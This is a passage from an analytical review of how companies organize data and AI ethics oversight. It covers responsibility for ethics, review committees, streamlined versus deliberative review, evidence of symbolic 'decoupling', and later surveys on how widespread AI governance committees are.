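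*Trust and Transparency in AI* (McCormack, Huyskes and colleagues, 2025) reports similar complaints from industry professionals in Ireland and the UK. Of the 15 participants, seven said that the ethical implications of AI decisions were unclear, 11 reported a lack of AI-specific standards, and 13 described a rush to introduce AI without properly considering the risks. The participants were recruited through the researchers' own professional networks, and many worked in IT, security or data analysis. They may not have known about all their companies' policies, but a policy that such staff don't know about is unlikely to guide their work.

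*From Values to Frameworks* (2026), an interview study about agentic AI (systems that carry out tasks with some independence), found that many participants relied on legal standards, company policy or business practice instead of responsible-AI values. This resembles the Ohio State result, but it isn't necessarily a bad sign. An engineer who cites company policy may be following a rule that someone else derived from an ethical principle, which is roughly how a policy should work.

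Some of the new rules may also exist simply to comply with the EU's AI Act, which became law in August 2024 and has requirements that take effect in stages.

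## Who reviewed projects and how decisions were made

Hirsch and colleagues asked survey respondents who had primary responsibility for the ethical risks of analytics at their company. It was a privacy officer at 32.1 percent of companies, a legal or compliance executive at another 32.1 percent, and a data ethics officer or someone similar at 14.3 percent. At 10.7 percent, no one in particular was responsible. The percentages fit 28 answers, so only four companies had given the job to a data ethics officer or someone similar. More than half of the people responsible had a background in law or compliance.

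Privacy officers seem to have got the work mostly by default. One privacy manager called their group "the de facto ethics team" because colleagues kept bringing it questions that went beyond privacy. The legal department had a stronger case, since it already checked uses of data throughout the company and was accustomed to judging risk where the rules were unclear. One interviewee's group had moved from compliance to legal partly to get away from "checkbox" thinking.

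### The data ethics officer

The position of chief data ethics officer was just emerging at the time. In the survey, 17 percent of companies had one, while almost 90 percent had a chief privacy officer.

A privacy officer mainly makes sure the company follows privacy law. A data ethics officer is responsible for all data about people that could harm them, including records with the names removed, and for risks such as bias and manipulation as well as privacy.

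Some of these officers had started in privacy and then changed their titles. One said her chief executive had told her, "I want compliance out of your title." Until then, product teams had mainly wanted to get past her check, but they took more interest once she began talking about customer trust, because they wanted more customers. At another company, the strategy office saw the need for a data ethics function and created one. Hirsch and colleagues conclude that data ethics was becoming a strategic activity, closer to customer relations than to compliance.

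That account comes from a few people describing their own new roles, though it may accurately reflect how managers saw their work. Treating ethics as strategy can also make it harder to stop a project. A compliance officer can point to a law, while an officer who argues from customer trust has a much weaker case when customers are unlikely to find out.

### How companies noticed problems

At some fast-moving technology companies, the central privacy or ethics team visited business units and asked developers about their projects. It could often settle a problem on the spot, but a small team couldn't reach every project. At the Silicon Valley company that gave up on its 34-page list of questions, 12 people supported 2,000 deployments around the world. The interviewee there had flown 250,000 miles that year and called the company's detection of issues "very spotty, and ad hoc."

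Larger and more established companies tended to use a hub-and-spoke arrangement, with a junior privacy or ethics employee in each business unit who referred difficult cases to a central team. These employees were close to the engineers and could see projects early. One ethics team also relied on the company's internal auditors, who were already visiting business units and passed on anything that looked relevant.

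Some companies were developing checklists, though none was ready to share one with the researchers. Hirsch and colleagues point instead to a fairness checklist that Madaio and colleagues at Microsoft Research published in 2020. Madaio's team interviewed 14 practitioners and designed the checklist with 48. It runs to almost six pages and covers six stages of a product's development, from the first idea to changes after launch. Its items include identifying whom a system might affect and considering dropping the project if the team can't reduce the harm. The practitioners warned that people might tick the boxes without thinking, and preferred to use a checklist to start a discussion.

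Outside advisers could catch things that employees missed. The Silicon Valley company had a standing board of academics and privacy advocates, who signed confidentiality agreements and saw technologies before release. The ethics team could also strengthen its case in internal arguments by pointing to independent board members who agreed with it. A search engine company asked a consumer panel whether it should let people share all their searches on Facebook. The panel unanimously said no, even though sharing would have been voluntary.

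Only 11.1 percent of survey respondents (consistent with three of 27) had an external advisory committee, though others may have consulted outsiders informally. Such committees can fail publicly, as in 2019, when Google dissolved an external council a week after creating it because of the reaction to one polarizing member.

### From the business unit to the committee

Most of the companies interviewed let local staff settle simple cases and required them to escalate hard ones. One interviewee compared this to an emergency room, where staff can treat cuts and scrapes but a doctor has to set broken bones. Another company did about 800 reviews a year. In most of them, a security specialist, a lawyer and an engineer looked at the project and approved it if it met the rules. A very large or new project could take two weeks and require a meeting of many departments.

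CompuCredit's scoring model illustrates the difference, although nothing is known about how the company reviewed it. A touring team would have learned about the marriage counseling pattern only if it had visited at the right time and asked the right question. A trained employee in the credit department would have been more likely to notice the pattern before the cuts began, and would have had a good reason to report it.

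At some companies, particularly technology companies, hard cases went to one senior privacy or ethics official. Most of the others sent them to a data ethics committee, whose members usually came from legal, privacy, security, communications, data analytics, engineering and the business unit that wanted the project. Some committees also included people from government affairs or corporate social responsibility. One committee considered whether to sell technology to a customer who might share it with the Chinese government for surveillance.

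The committees generally worked by consensus, though some used majority votes. One interviewee didn't want their committee to vote. Its members kept discussing and changing a project until everyone was comfortable with it, and the interviewee said of this agreement that "it always happens." Consensus in principle lets any member block a project, but if agreement always comes, that committee improves projects and seldom, if ever, stops one. A lone objector may also give in after enough meetings.

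Committees also differed in their formal power. Some could cancel a project or contract, while others could only make recommendations to the business unit. Hirsch and colleagues advise companies to have the committee report to someone senior enough for its judgments to influence decisions.

The Ohio State researchers use Microsoft's AETHER committee (AI and Ethics in Engineering and Research) as their public example of a committee with a veto. They write that it vetoed major sales contracts and put significant limits on others, citing a 2018 GeekWire news report based on statements by Eric Horvitz, a leading Microsoft researcher. Refusing a sale is better evidence of commitment than publishing principles, because it costs the company money. But this account comes from Microsoft itself and describes the committee as it was in 2018.

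Some companies modeled their committees on the institutional review boards that approve university research on human subjects. The law professor Ryan Calo had proposed similar boards for companies in 2013. One interviewee thought the model was too slow for business, where a month's delay can end a project. Another worried that it covered only the company's own projects. A supplier with bad data or a customer with bad intentions can do just as much damage, so some companies also reviewed their business partners.

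### Streamlined and deliberative review

Hirsch and colleagues group these practices into two models. In streamlined review, senior staff visit the business units, decide most issues there and take the hardest to an executive with direct access to the chief executive. In deliberative review, local staff spot the issues and a committee decides the hard ones, sometimes with outside advice.

Streamlined review is faster because one person can decide, but it covers less than committee review, and the difference grows with the size of the company. The researchers also expect committees to make better decisions, since people from different departments notice different things. This is plausible, but they had no measure of decision quality. Committee members also work for the same company, and most probably want the project to succeed.

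The researchers predict that deliberative review will become faster as committees turn past decisions into guidance for local staff, and they think even fast-paced companies should then prefer it. But each of the two models combines choices that a company could make separately. A company could get much of the same benefit by writing down the decisions of a single executive. It could also solve most of the coverage problem by placing staff in every business unit, without having a committee.

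The authors also suggest, based on what they call a rather limited interview sample, that technology companies tend to use streamlined review and companies in heavily regulated industries tend to use deliberative review. As with precedents, they think regulated companies could adapt systems they already had. The evidence for this hypothesis is thin. The book's chapter on management processes cites only one interview for the streamlined model, the one at the Silicon Valley company. That company also had a standing external board, which the authors associate with the deliberative model.

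A later survey by EY, a professional services firm that sells advice on AI, fits the hypothesis poorly. It found that 74 percent of technology, media and telecommunications companies had an internal or external committee to oversee their responsible AI principles, compared with 61 percent of companies in other industries. The hypothesis could still be correct, because a company with an oversight committee may let one executive decide the hard cases. Banks and hospitals may also differ from the rest of the "other industries" group.

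### How common committees were

In the Ohio State survey, 33.3 percent of respondents said their company used formal review by a committee, advisory board or similar body. Just over 40 percent said their company had only an informal process or none. These percentages are consistent with nine and 11 respondents out of 27.

Nine companies out of 27 are too few for a precise estimate of how common committees were among such companies. Even if the 27 had been a random sample, a 95 percent Wilson interval, a standard range of uncertainty for a percentage from a small sample, would run from about 19 to 52 percent. The interval doesn't account for self-selection, which probably made the observed share too high.

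The book says elsewhere that most of the companies interviewed had set up a committee. This is compatible with the survey result, since the researchers chose interviewees who were prominent in the field. Only 14 interviewees worked for companies, so "most" could mean as few as eight.

The survey question was about how companies *identified* ethical risks, which may also explain some of the difference. A respondent whose company had local staff identify the risks and a committee decide what to do about them could reasonably have chosen a different answer.

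### Whether the reviews were only symbolic

A company can set up a committee to reassure regulators and customers and then ignore its advice. Organizational sociologists call this gap between formal policy and practice "decoupling." Hirsch and colleagues could not rule out decoupling based on what managers and advisers told them.

For *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics* (2023), Ali, Christin and colleagues looked for decoupling by interviewing 25 people closer to the products, mostly current or former ethics staff at technology companies. They also spent about 40 hours at public talks, conferences and webinars in 2022. One of the four researchers worked at Google.

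Product teams were usually friendly to the ethics staff, but they had launch dates to meet and often asked for a review only at the end, when changes were expensive. Companies rewarded teams for meeting numerical targets, and harm that hadn't happened was hard to measure. Frequent reorganizations, which gave one intern three bosses in three months, also broke up the working relationships that ethics staff depended on.

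Because the staff had little authority, objecting to a launch was personally risky. One man left his company because he expected to become a whistleblower with no protection. Interviewees thought the risk was greater for people from marginalized groups.

Ali and colleagues also interviewed a director at a large technology company who did not work on ethics. He said he had never needed to consult the fairness team, because the company already reviewed its launches and was well managed. But academics had repeatedly criticized his part of the company for racial bias in its algorithms. If a survey had asked him about review procedures, he would probably have described a system that worked.

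For *Minimum Viable Ethics* (2024), Ahlawat, Winecoff and Mayer conducted interviews between February and July 2023 with 26 people who worked on AI ethics at eight technology companies. They left out legal and policy teams, so they spoke to almost none of the kinds of managers in the Ohio State study. Some companies had formal release reviews with several checkpoints and mandatory documents. Senior leaders apparently read the documents closely and sometimes questioned whether a team had picked only favorable data. Reviewers could require essential changes before release.

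Ethics staff had much more control over measuring problems than over fixing them. At a company with established guidelines and release procedures, managers gave one scientist three months before a major launch and said, "It doesn't matter what you find." Product teams acted more readily when staff could present an issue as a matter of regulation or product quality. Other concerns rarely got priority, which is what Ahlawat and colleagues mean by "minimum viable ethics." Several interviewees accepted this division of labor, saying that their job was to inform product managers, who should make the final decision.

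Together, these studies suggest that having a review procedure is weak evidence that a company changes its products. Some reviews clearly did lead to changes, so review is not always just for appearances. The findings come mainly from technology companies and may not apply to a committee at a bank or a drug company. Neither study followed individual projects from review to release, and people frustrated with their employers may have been more willing to talk.

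Hirsch and colleagues would probably accept much of this objection, since they don't present current practice as best practice. That answers it where they are only describing what companies do. But they are evaluating a practice when they predict that committees will make better decisions, and those decisions matter only if product teams follow them.

### Whether committees have spread

The authors expected more companies to set up data ethics committees as the risks of analytics became clearer. Later surveys mostly report higher figures, but their respondents and questions were different.

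The *AI Governance Profession Report 2025*, by the IAPP and Credo AI, uses a spring 2024 survey of more than 670 people in 45 countries. It found that 39 percent of organizations had an AI governance committee, including committees that also discuss other topics. Some of these may be older privacy or risk committees that added AI to their agenda. Among organizations working on AI governance, the figure was 49 percent. Both publishers have a commercial interest in the field, since the IAPP trains and certifies governance professionals and Credo AI sells governance software. The IAPP sent its 2025 governance survey to its own members, according to its *Organizational Digital Governance Report*. If it recruited the same way in 2024, the sample favored organizations that already employed privacy specialists.

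Reuel, Connolly and colleagues surveyed senior executives at 1,000 organizations in February and March 2024 and presented the results in 2025 in *Responsible AI in the Global Context*. Of these organizations, 45.5 percent had an AI ethics board and 51.8 percent had a responsible AI team drawn from several disciplines. The questionnaire listed cross-functional committees of senior executives separately, so the figure for ethics boards doesn't count every committee. The researchers came from Stanford and the consulting firm Accenture, which helped to fund the work and sells services in this area. They included only companies that had at least $500 million in annual revenue and either saw specific AI risks or expected regulation.

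| Survey | Data collected | What the figure counts | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hirsch and colleagues | Nov. 2019–Jan. 2020 | Formal review by a committee or similar body to identify risks | 33% |
| Ohio State's second survey | Feb.–July 2023 | An internal committee for responsible AI | 56% |
| *AI Governance Profession Report 2025* | Spring 2024 | A committee that discusses AI, alone or with other topics | 39% |
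| Reuel and colleagues | Feb.–March 2024 | An AI ethics board | 45.5% |

These figures don't form a trend. Both 2024 results are within the range of uncertainty around the first one, and the highest figure is from 2023. The numbers for outside advisers would suggest a decline, from 11 percent in the first Ohio State survey to 3 percent with an external AI council in the 2024 IAPP survey, but that comparison is no more reliable than the others. The forecast is still plausible, since many more companies now use AI and have laws to prepare for, but these surveys can't confirm it.

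There is better evidence that arrangements like those interviewees described still exist. In the IAPP and Credo AI report, privacy and legal departments again most often had primary responsibility, at 22 percent each, followed by IT at 17 percent. Mastercard's central team screens AI projects and sends potentially high-risk ones to a council of senior leaders, which advises on how to reduce the risks. IBM has compliance specialists in its business units and an AI Ethics Board that decides on policy and practice. Both companies provided these descriptions as case studies.

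Reuel and colleagues also found a large gap between having structures and putting safeguards into practice. Nine percent of organizations reached the top level for structures and processes, but only 0.8 percent did so for measures that reduce the risks of particular systems. The scoring probably exaggerates the difference, because organizations got partial credit for structures they were still developing but none for safeguards that weren't fully in operation.

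Other recent surveys also suggest that governance lags behind the use of AI. EY's *AI adoption outpaces governance as risk awareness among the C-suite remains low* (2025) reported that only a third of companies had responsible controls for their current AI models. The AI Company Data Initiative's *Responsible AI in Practice* (2026), which covers almost 3,000 companies, found that many were experimenting with AI faster than they were formalizing accountability and oversight. Morrison's *AI Governance* (2026) summarizes a June 2026 Conference Board survey of 130 executives, which found that many large companies had built AI governance into their risk and oversight structures but that implementation was uneven.
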